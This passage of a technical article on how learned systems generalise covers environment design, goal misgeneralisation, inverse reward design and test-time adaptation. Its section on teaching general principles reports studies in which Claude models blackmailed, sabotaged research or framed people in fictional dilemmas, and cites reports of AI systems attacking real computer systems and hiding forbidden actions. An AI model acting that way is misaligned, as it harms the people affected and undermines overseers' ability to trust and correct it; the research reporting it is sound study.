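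The teacher looks for environments where the student has high regret, measured here by how far the expected reward $V$ of its policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible. The student tries to make its highest regret as low as possible:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_\theta\;\big[V^\theta(\pi^*_\theta)-V^\theta(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for the environment with parameters $\theta$. Three invented mazes show why the teacher uses regret rather than the failure rate.

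| Maze | Best possible success rate | Student's success rate | Student's failure rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 100% | 95% | 5% | 5 points |
| Long, winding path | 90% | 30% | 70% | 60 points |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

A teacher that selects environments with high regret chooses the winding path until the student has mastered it, then moves on to something harder. If it selected for failure instead, it would keep choosing the walled-in goal, where the student can learn nothing.

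The best possible policy is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate regret. Prioritised Level Replay stores earlier environments and mostly replays those where the results differ most from the student's predictions, along with some that the student has not practised recently. ACCEL makes small edits to high-regret environments, assuming that a small edit changes the regret only slightly. This finds difficult environments faster than random sampling, which rarely produces them when environments have many parameters.

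In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) extended the approach to games with an opponent. His teacher chooses the environment and the opponent together, because a track that is easy against one driver can be hard against another. As training went on, the laser-tag arenas had more walls and the racing tracks had more sharp bends, though no one had planned this progression.

The teacher can only set the parameters that the designers gave it. If these control only the walls, the student will never practise on a slippery floor, however long it trains.

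### Wildfires on an unseen island

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, tested how the choice of training environments affects a policy's performance in a new place. They used a detailed simulation of aerial firefighting in which a learned coordinator gives each of ten aircraft a new tactic every ten minutes. One coordinator trained on fires in Palisades, a coastal town in California, and another on fires in a town in the Pyrenees, where most fires escape whatever the aircraft do. A third trained on fires in both places, with the same total of 150,000 simulated fires. The researchers then tested all three on 1,000 fires on Salamis, a Greek island where none of them had trained.

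A score near 1 means little damage, and a fire that escapes the region lowers the score by one point. For comparison, the researchers tested random tactics and a fixed rule that sends one type of aircraft to protect towns and the other to protect water sources.

| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
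| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The Palisades coordinator was excellent in Palisades but did worse than random tactics on Salamis. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy. Even random tactics usually succeeded there, so the coordinator had little chance to learn which tactics make a difference. The Pyrenees coordinator also trained in only one place, but did almost as well on Salamis as the one that trained in both. Difficulty seems to have mattered more than variety here, which fits the idea behind regret-based training.

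The difference between 0.785 and 0.824 may be due to chance. The study describes a single training run for each of these coordinators, and the experiments on underspecification showed that changing the seed alone can alter performance in new conditions. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the Palisades coordinator's much lower score.

Variety within a single place also mattered. Another coordinator trained in the Pyrenees on fires that always started at the same point. It scored 0.927 on those fires but −0.069 on fires that started elsewhere in the same four square kilometres. The order of training also had an effect. A coordinator that spent the first half of its training in Palisades and the second half in the Pyrenees had a lower average score across the two places than the one trained only in the Pyrenees, perhaps because it forgot some of what it had learned in Palisades.

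None of this made the policies robust to much worse weather. In hotter, drier and windier conditions in Palisades, the score of the coordinator trained in both places fell from 0.973 to 0.380. The fixed rule's score fell to 0.148, so the learned policy was still the better choice, but many more fires escaped than in milder weather. Ten aircraft may not have been enough to contain some of them. A policy can have low regret in such conditions and still not perform acceptably.

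### Broad pretraining

Developers now get much of the variety in their training data from pretraining, in which a model first learns from a very large general collection of images or text. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on their own task. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of pictures will encounter fewer scenes unlike its training data, and its developers do not need to guess which properties to randomise.

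Pretraining does not remove underspecification. D'Amour and Heller report that image models pretrained on 300 million pictures showed a similar pattern to the smaller ones. Changing only the fine-tuning seed made their accuracy on corrupted pictures vary much more than their ordinary scores did. In Tobin and colleagues' robot experiments, pretraining on real photographs helped when there were few simulated images, but a network that started from random weights did nearly as well when given enough simulated images.

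Language-model agents have had still broader pretraining, but the earlier experiment with partial instructions showed that even frontier models often miss requirements they could have discovered. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from practice in imperfect conditions. They trained two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B, on simulated service tasks. In some attempts, the user was vague, changed their mind or added irrelevant details. In others, the agent's software tools returned errors or gave incomplete or misleading results. The training program made these disturbances more frequent and severe whenever the agent's success rate with them came within five percentage points of its rate without them. This kept the practice near the limit of the agent's ability, much as a teacher does in environment design.

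On retail tasks with similar kinds of disturbance, the larger model succeeded in 31.1% of attempts before this training. The same type of training without disturbances raised the success rate to 37.7%, and training with them raised it to 43.2%. Across six kinds of task and both models, including disturbances in training added about one to seven percentage points. It also improved results on ordinary benchmarks without disturbances. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do. The gains suggest that broadly pretrained models can still benefit from practice with the specific ways users and tools go wrong.

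### When no fixed policy can work

All these methods have a limit that more data, a larger model or better training cannot remove. Suppose a company buys delivery robots from two suppliers. A positive steering command turns one supplier's robots left and the other's right. Both types have the same camera, and the picture shows a kerb just ahead on the right, so the robot has to turn left immediately. The picture is identical for both types, but the correct command is positive for one and negative for the other.

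Let $p$ be the probability that a policy gives the positive command when it receives this picture. It then succeeds with probability $p$ on the first type and $1-p$ on the second. These add up to 1, so

$$\min(p,\,1-p)\le\tfrac12$$

No policy that sees only the current picture can succeed more than half the time on both types. If 70% of the robots come from the first supplier, training for the best average success produces a policy that always gives the positive command, which works on that 70% and never on the rest. Worst-case training can do no better than tossing a coin to choose the command. A network that learns to predict the correct command, $+1$ or $-1$, by minimising squared error may do worse than either. If the two types are equally common, its best prediction is zero, the average of the two commands, and every robot drives straight on.

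The limit applies only when the two environments demand incompatible actions. Let $A_1(o)$ and $A_2(o)$ be the sets of acceptable actions in the two environments after the same observation $o$. A fixed policy that sees only $o$ can reliably act acceptably in both exactly when the sets have an action in common:

$$A_1(o)\cap A_2(o)\neq\varnothing$$

A wet road and black ice can look the same to a car's camera, but driving slowly is acceptable on both. If the robots had enough room to stop before the kerb, stopping would be acceptable for both types.

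Classifiers face the same limit when identical inputs need different answers. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore exclude environments where the way the answer depends on its causes changes arbitrarily, because prediction would be impossible. Tobin and colleagues avoided a similar ambiguity in their robot experiment by keeping the table's height fixed in the simulator. A single image from an uncalibrated camera may not show how high the table is, so if they had randomised the height, the same image could have had several correct answers.

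When no action is acceptable in both environments, the policy needs more information. The company could give each robot a code for its supplier, just as Çetinkaya and colleagues gave their coordinators a code for the current location. The robot could also turn slightly while it is still far from the kerb and check which way the picture moves. A policy can use that evidence only if it takes recent history into account, as the adaptive systems in a later section do.

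## Objectives that hold only where they were designed

A policy can fail in a new environment by losing its skill, as when a delivery robot gets stuck in deep snow, or by skilfully doing the wrong thing. If every house on a robot's training routes had a blue door, it might carry a parcel for number 14, which has a red door, to a neighbour whose door is blue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the first a failure of capability generalisation and the second **goal misgeneralisation**. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. An accident with a heavy vehicle can also be very bad, so the argument applies best to agents with many options.

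The distinction depends on being able to tell that an agent is pursuing a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One is that it is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following an arbitrary rule that serves no goal. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent's reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

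where each side is the probability of that path under one explanation, averaged over all the goals or rules considered. They tried this in a small grid world where the goal had always been on the same square. When they moved the goal, one policy still went straight to the old square, and the calculation made it more than 99.9% likely to be goal-directed. A policy that got stuck when they moved its starting point came out at about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to guess the agent's goal and test the guess.

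### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, using small neural networks and simple video games. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A program generated many different training levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

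The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. This is the same underspecification problem as before, but with goals instead of image features.

The CoinRun agent scored badly on a reward that described exactly what its designers wanted. By contrast, an agent given a bad reward typically scores well on it while doing something its designers did not want.

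Either "go right" or "go to the wall" could explain the agent's behaviour, so the researchers tested which it had learned by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. But the critic, a second part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different substitute for the coin, giving its highest values to positions just before the wall whether or not a coin was visible.

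Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent still used the cheese's usual location as a cue unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

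Another of their mazes shows that the intended goal can itself be unclear. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training was consistent with either goal.

*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports an agent that did pursue the coin after continuing to learn on the new levels without reward information. This is a case of adaptation because the agent's behaviour changed in response to the new environment.

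### Treating the written reward as evidence

The reward is also often incomplete, because its designer had only certain conditions in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) expresses this as an independence assumption, under which the reward the designer wrote gives no further information about the environment the agent will act in once we know what the designer wants.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't account for it. A robot that optimizes that function as written may drive into lava.

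Their proposal is to treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the environment she was thinking about. The reward for a path is a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ counts features of the path, such as cells of each terrain, and $w$ says how good or bad each feature is. The robot knows the weights $\tilde w$ that Alice wrote and the environment $\tilde M$ that she designed them for. It works out which paths those weights would produce in $\tilde M$ and records their average feature counts, $\tilde\phi$. It then assumes that Alice was likelier to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour would be by her true standards. Bayes' rule gives the probability that her true weights are $w$:

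$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before the robot sees Alice's reward, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

On an invented map of the design environment, the robot can reach the target over six cells of dirt or three of grass. Alice's reward is −1 per cell of dirt, −3 per cell of grass, and 0 for lava because she never thought about it. The dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −9, so the robot takes the dirt route.

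Suppose the robot starts out unsure whether a cell of grass really costs 3 or 1. To keep the sum short, let Alice have had only two rewards to choose from, one for each route, and let $\beta=1$. If grass really costs 3, the probability that she would pick the reward favouring dirt is

$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-9}}\approx 95\%$$

If the penalty for grass is 1, the grass route's true value is −3 and the probability is about 5%. If the robot initially considers both penalties equally likely, it ends up 95% sure that the penalty is 3.

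The robot learns nothing about lava. Neither route in the design environment contains any, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to a cell of lava being worth −10, 0 or +10, those probabilities stay the same.

Now the robot has to cross a new map. It can take a direct route across two cells of dirt and two of lava, or a detour across six cells of dirt.

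| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −22 | −2 | +18 | −2 | −22 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that uses Alice's reward literally takes the direct route, because it scores −2. So does one that maximises the average, which means that being uncertain is not enough to keep it out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample some possible weights $w_i$ and choose the path $\xi$ with the best worst case:

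$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

This robot takes the detour, although nobody told it that lava is dangerous.

Tests of the method used simulated maps. The design maps had only dirt and grass around the target, while 5% of each test map was lava. A robot using the method ended up in lava less often than one that followed the reward literally. It also did better when lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, although the two sensors' readings had always matched in the design environment. The robot headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors.

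### What inverse reward design depends on

The robot's sensors and software have to represent the new thing in some way. In the easiest tests, the robot had an indicator for lava. In a harder version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it 50 raw numbers for each cell, none of which stood for lava. The method worked nearly as well when the reward was a function of those numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the planner then received some lava cells labelled "target".

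The true reward must also be among those the robot considers. If the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the restriction to weighted sums and requires only a set of possible rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible, but someone still has to choose that set.

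The method can also lead the robot to misinterpret a designer's mistakes. If lava had been on the shortest route in the design environment and Alice had forgotten to penalise it, the robot would have inferred that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her errors as independent and say that systematic errors need a better model.

Caution can make a robot miss rewards. The robot in the table would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava, because it has no information about what either is worth. Caution can also leave it doing nothing. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and lava blocks the detour as well. The direct route then has a worst case of −12, so a robot that scores 0 for staying put will stay put, even if the "lava" is only red leaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the main remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions, which works if someone is there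 to answer.

The robot's caution also depends on what it compares its options with, because rewards are only relative. In their tests, the best comparison was with the robot's typical behaviour in the design environment. They suspect this was because the test maps still allowed similar paths.

The designer can also reduce the uncertainty by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these rewards into one probability distribution. But it then plans with the distribution's average, which in the lava example leads into the lava unless one of the design environments contained lava.

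Finally, the calculation takes a lot of computing power because the term $\tilde Z(w)$ covers every reward the designer might have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a sample of rewards instead. They also tried treating the written reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour, for which standard methods exist. Both shortcuts worked on small maps, but planning remained a bottleneck for anything more complex.

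Inverse reward design would not have helped in CoinRun, where the written reward was already correct. The robots in the inverse reward design experiments plan their paths directly from the inferred reward, but a policy trained on that reward could still learn to move right instead of toward the coin.

### Penalising side effects

Running over a neighbour's flowers is a negative side effect, a harm that occurs because the reward left something out. Designers could try to prevent such harms without guessing what people value, by penalising the agent for changing things unnecessarily:

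$$r'(\xi)=r(\xi)-\lambda\, d(s_\xi,\,s_0)$$

Here $d$ measures how much the state of the world after the path, $s_\xi$, differs from a baseline $s_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a parcel robot can take a shortcut that scores −2 and crushes eight plants, or a detour that scores −6 and crushes none. If each crushed plant counts as one unit of change, the robot takes the detour whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5. The designers did not have to list plants as a hazard, so the same rule would also protect a kind of garden ornament they had never seen.

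Choosing $d$ is difficult, much as defining novelty was. If each metre of wheel tracks in fresh snow also counts as one unit, then at $\lambda=1$ the tracks from a 30-metre trip add a penalty of 30. A delivery is worth only 10, so the system never makes it. The parcel on the doorstep is also a change, so the designers have to exempt it.

The penalty also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the state of the world when the robot set out, the robot can reduce its penalty by shutting a gate that a resident has since opened. Comparing the result with what would have happened without the robot avoids this, but requires predicting well what everybody else would have done.

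A side-effect penalty also doesn't cover every case. It might not keep the robot out of the lava, because the robot would barely change the lava by entering it. It wouldn't penalize an agent for running past a coin, because that changes nothing.

### Teaching general principles

Developers can try to teach a language model the reasons behind good behaviour and hope that it applies them in situations they did not foresee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They think the models did badly mostly because earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting the models fell back on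 how AIs behave in the text they had first learned from, much of it science fiction.

The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average across the three dilemmas, after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
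| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the model in the training examples always behaves well. Only the explanations differ, and they accounted for most of the improvement. Good behaviour in a dilemma can have several motives, just as running to the end of a CoinRun level could, and an explanation helps to distinguish them. But the answers with better explanations were also better overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. For the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

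The advice training is the most interesting for unforeseen conditions because it is so unlike the tests. In the training, a person faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and can act. The model trained on advice also did best of those compared on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

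Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to chat exercises helped a little.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that examples of behaviour do not fully determine a model's values. They trained models first on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of behaviour. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could learn different values from identical examples.

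Removing bad examples from the training data can also fail to remove an unwanted behaviour. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied models that learn from another model's answers, including one that resorted to blackmail in the same kind of fictional test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different model's removed the behaviour, but deleting both the prompts and the answers did not.

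### Why the evidence seems to conflict

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside the models, gave a gloomier assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have, among other things, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

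The conflict may partly reflect the difference between typical training and the best training. Kutasov and colleagues tried many data sets, and several carried over badly. They also found a narrow context of the kind Lindsey describes. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The tests may also differ in how far they are from the training. Advising a person about a dilemma and facing one are different tasks, but the moral choice is explicit in both. An agent that spends hours on a coding job may pass a point where it should stop, even though nothing in the text resembles a dilemma. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that fixes for ten failures, such as deception and flattery, carried over to an unseen benchmark, to long conversations and to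 larger models. These results are encouraging, but they cover kinds of failure that researchers had already described and learned to measure.

Later training is another possible explanation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in situations close to those the documents described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. Whether the documents showed good or bad AIs made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later training, but that training was itself meant to make the model harmless, so their result does not show whether the improvements would survive long training on coding or mathematics.

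To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of a single base model on the advice data, the similar dilemmas or neither, and put them all through the same long training in reasoning and agent work. Next, they would test the copies on situations steadily less like the training, ending with ordinary jobs in which the ethical problem is easy to miss. If the advice-trained copy still did better in those jobs, the poor generalisation that Lindsey reports would look like a problem with particular training recipes. If it had lost its advantage even in the fictional dilemmas, the later training would be the cause. If the advantage survived in those dilemmas but faded as the situations became less familiar, that would mean the model had learned to recognise a dilemma but had learned much less about what to do when a situation doesn't look like one.

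## Adaptation: systems that change their behaviour in use

Adaptation is a change in a system's behaviour during use, in response to evidence about its environment. The delivery robots in the section on robustness show why it can be necessary. The two types turn opposite ways on the same command, and the current picture does not show which type a robot is. A robot that remembers what its last command did can do better than one that uses only the current picture.

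Suppose that 30% of the robots are of the second type. While still far from the kerb, a robot makes a gentle turn and watches which way the picture moves. Because of bumps in the pavement, this test gives the right answer only 95% of the time. If the result points to the second type, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the robot is of that type at

$$\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.05}\approx 89\%$$

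A second turn with the same result raises it to more than 99%, and the robot can steer correctly when it reaches the kerb.

The robot adapted, because its response to a given picture changed as a result of what it had found out. This counts as adaptation even if we describe the robot as following one rule throughout, with its whole history as the input. A car that brakes at a red light is not adapting, because it would have braked at the same light yesterday. A car that remembers that a pedestrian has walked behind a van is a borderline case, because the memory affects what the car does but not its estimate of how the world works.

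Retraining by the developer is different because the change happens between versions. People choose new data, train a new version and test it, so someone can inspect the change before release.

An adaptive system's action can be written as

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(o_t,z_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $z_t$ is a summary of earlier evidence and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some methods change only $z_t$ during use, and others change $\theta$. Agents that plan with an explicit model of the world can also revise that model.

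### Changing only the estimate of the situation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents rapid motor adaptation, a method that lets a 12 kg four-legged robot adjust its walk to the ground within fractions of a second. Learning by trial and error on each new surface would have caused repeated falls and damaged the robot, and an earlier method of this kind needed four to eight minutes of data in every new setting. The team therefore did all the training in simulation, in two phases.

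In the first phase, the policy receives information from the simulator that a real robot would not have. Seventeen numbers, $e_t$, describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A network compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t=\mu(e_t)$, and the policy uses these and its sensor readings to choose the next movement. The network and the policy learn together by reinforcement learning, so $z_t$ comes to hold the information in $e_t$ that helps the robot walk.

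In the second phase, another network, $\phi$, learns to estimate $z_t$ from the robot's states and actions over the last half second, by minimising

$$\big\|\phi(\text{recent states and actions})-z_t\big\|^2$$

This is possible because how a joint moves after a command depends on the load and the ground; a foot slides further on oil than on concrete, for example. During this phase the simulated robot walks using $\phi$'s own estimates, including the bad ones, so the training data contain stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, $\phi$ updates its estimate ten times a second, and the weights of both networks stay fixed.

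The table shows how often different controllers succeeded in simulation. Conditions changed more often in testing than in training and went slightly beyond the training range, with loads of up to 7 kg instead of 6.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true $z_t$ | 76.2% |
| Policy that receives $\phi$'s estimate | 73.5% |
| Single policy trained for all conditions, without $z_t$ | 62.4% |
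| Policy trained with $z_t$, but with $\phi$ switched off | 52.1% |
| Policy that finds $z_t$ by trial and error in each new setting | 41.7% |

The second and third rows compare adaptation with robustness directly, since both controllers were trained with the same reward and type of network. According to Kumar and colleagues, the results differ because a policy that cannot distinguish ice from concrete has to walk cautiously on both. The fourth row shows a drawback of adaptation, which is that a policy that has learned to rely on an estimate does worse without it than a policy that never had one.

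The researchers also wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oily sheet, and it succeeded in 90% of the runs. In one recorded run, the estimate changed soon after the first slip, and the robot recovered its rhythm by using more force. The robot also got down some steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although the simulator had contained no stairs. The network's eight numbers only have to lead to a suitable movement, which does not require identifying oil or stairs. But a sudden drop, or rocks that caught several legs at once, could still make the robot fall.

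In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a policy that adapted to physical conditions, such as the cube's size and weight, without being given estimates of them. They trained it in simulation under widely randomised conditions and gave it a memory, an internal state that carries information from one moment to the next. On the real hand, the best policy completed the equivalent of a very hard scramble in two of ten attempts with sensors inside the cube, and in none with cameras alone.

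The researchers tested adaptation separately, in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand repeatedly flipped the cube. Flip times levelled off at about four seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. Part of the improvement came from the cube's better position in the hand. But when they erased the policy's memory after ten flips, the next flips were slower and then sped up again, so the memory had helped too.

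Changing the simulated physics without erasing the memory caused more failures than erasing it, so an outdated estimate of the physics can be worse than none. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy kept making movements suited to the old physics. When they disabled a random finger joint after ten flips, failures jumped and then declined, but the hand never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been disabled from the start.

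The researchers also trained a small network to predict the cube's size and weight from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. For weight, which probably matters less for turning the cube's faces, accuracy was only 50–60%.

Language models adapt in a similar way through in-context learning, where text they have already read affects what they do next. Suppose a coding agent runs a command and gets an error because the company uses an older version of the program. The error message stays in its context, so the agent can use the older form of the command for the rest of the session. Its weights do not change, and the next session starts without this knowledge unless the agent has saved a note. *When Successful Strategies Fail*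 (2026) studies how well command-line agents cope with such changes. A later section covers this subject.

A fixed set of weights or rules still limits what a system can adapt to. In *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities*, Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot that had to keep a set distance from an object without measuring it directly. They gave the robot four physical relationships, such as that nearby objects shift more in view when the robot moves sideways. Feedback determined how much each relationship influenced the robot's movements. The robot coped with 16 of 17 conditions that its designers had not considered, including moving targets and obstacles. It failed when it could control only its acceleration and had no measurement of its speed, because the four relationships were then provably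 insufficient.

### Changing the weights without labels

When fog changes the pictures that a classifier receives, nobody is there to supply the right answers. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, therefore adjust the model by using its own confidence. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, so they tried to reduce error by reducing entropy.

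For each batch of pictures, Tent first recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its internal signals, which keeps the signals in their usual range even if fog has lowered the contrast of every picture. It then slightly adjusts the scale and shift of these signals to reduce entropy. The scale and shift values make up less than 1% of the model. On a set of heavily corrupted small pictures, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with the new averages and spreads alone, and 14.3% with both steps. Most of the improvement came from the first step, which does not use the model's confidence.

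An invented case shows how reducing entropy can go wrong. A pedestrian detector gives probability $p$ to "no pedestrian", and its score is $s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is positive when it favours that answer. The entropy then changes with the score as follows:

$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,p(1-p)$$

Reducing entropy always pushes the score further from zero without changing its sign. The formula does not include the right answer. *ZeroSiam* (2025) makes the same point about entropy minimisation in general.

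Suppose the car takes ten pictures in snow, and there is a pedestrian in every one. In seven of them, the detector is 80% confident that there is no pedestrian, a score of about 1.4. In the other three, it is 62% confident that there is one, a score of about −0.5. Suppose also that adaptation changes only one number, which it adds to every score. Each of the seven errors pushes this number up with a strength of 0.22, and each correct answer pushes it down with a strength of 0.12. The number therefore rises, and once it passes 0.5, the three correct answers become wrong too. The average entropy falls from 0.55 towards zero, as intended, but accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

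Wang and colleagues reported a failure of this kind in which a model trained on handwritten digits adapted to photographs of house numbers, and its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which deals with medical images, traces some failures to before adaptation starts, when a distribution shift can make the model group distinct classes together. Reducing entropy then reinforces the wrong grouping.

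Errors can also build up, because each update starts from the result of the last. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested several methods on sequences of 7.5 million pictures in which one kind of corruption gradually gave way to another. The table compares accuracy on these sequences with accuracy on an earlier test a tenth as long.

| Method | Shorter test | Longer test, medium difficulty |
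|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New averages and spreads only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA, which ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA, which also penalises large changes to the weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb, which restores the original weights every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA did extremely well on the shorter test but was useless by the end of the longer one. The method recalculates the averages and spreads for each batch, so they carry nothing over and did not cause a collapse. EATA did well here, but with another type of network it scored 38.5% on the longer test, compared with 42.0% for no adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb. RDumb regularly discards everything the model has learned in use and still had the highest accuracy in the table, so most of the useful adaptation seems to have been short-term.

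A system in use has no labels to show that it has collapsed. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) observes that a collapsed model has very low entropy, so the quantity that the method minimises looks best when the model has failed. The paper therefore uses suspiciously low average entropy as an alarm that triggers a return to the original weights. An alarm based on one-sided predictions can go off when nothing is wrong, since a model that labels every vehicle a bus may have collapsed or may be at a bus station. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that such false alarms do little harm, and that making the alarm more sensitive improved performance.

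### Repairing a model of the world

An agent that plans with an explicit model can compare what it predicted with what happened. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, built a framework called HYDRA around such comparisons. It works in a loop:

1. **Detect.** The agent keeps expectations about its own behaviour and looks for results that diverge from them.
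2. **Diagnose.** It considers which parts of its model could explain the divergence.
3. **Revise.** It searches through possible changes to the model for one that restores its competence, and plans with the revised model.

HYDRA has been used for a harder version of cart-pole, a bird-launching game and a construction task in Minecraft. In cart-pole, a pole that falls faster than predicted might mean stronger gravity or a shorter pole. An agent could simulate its recorded movements under each explanation and keep the one that best fits the observed motion. The cart-pole agent described in the section on novelty could not change the physical constants in its model. An agent that can change them still will not account for a steady sideways wind unless its search can add a new force to the model.

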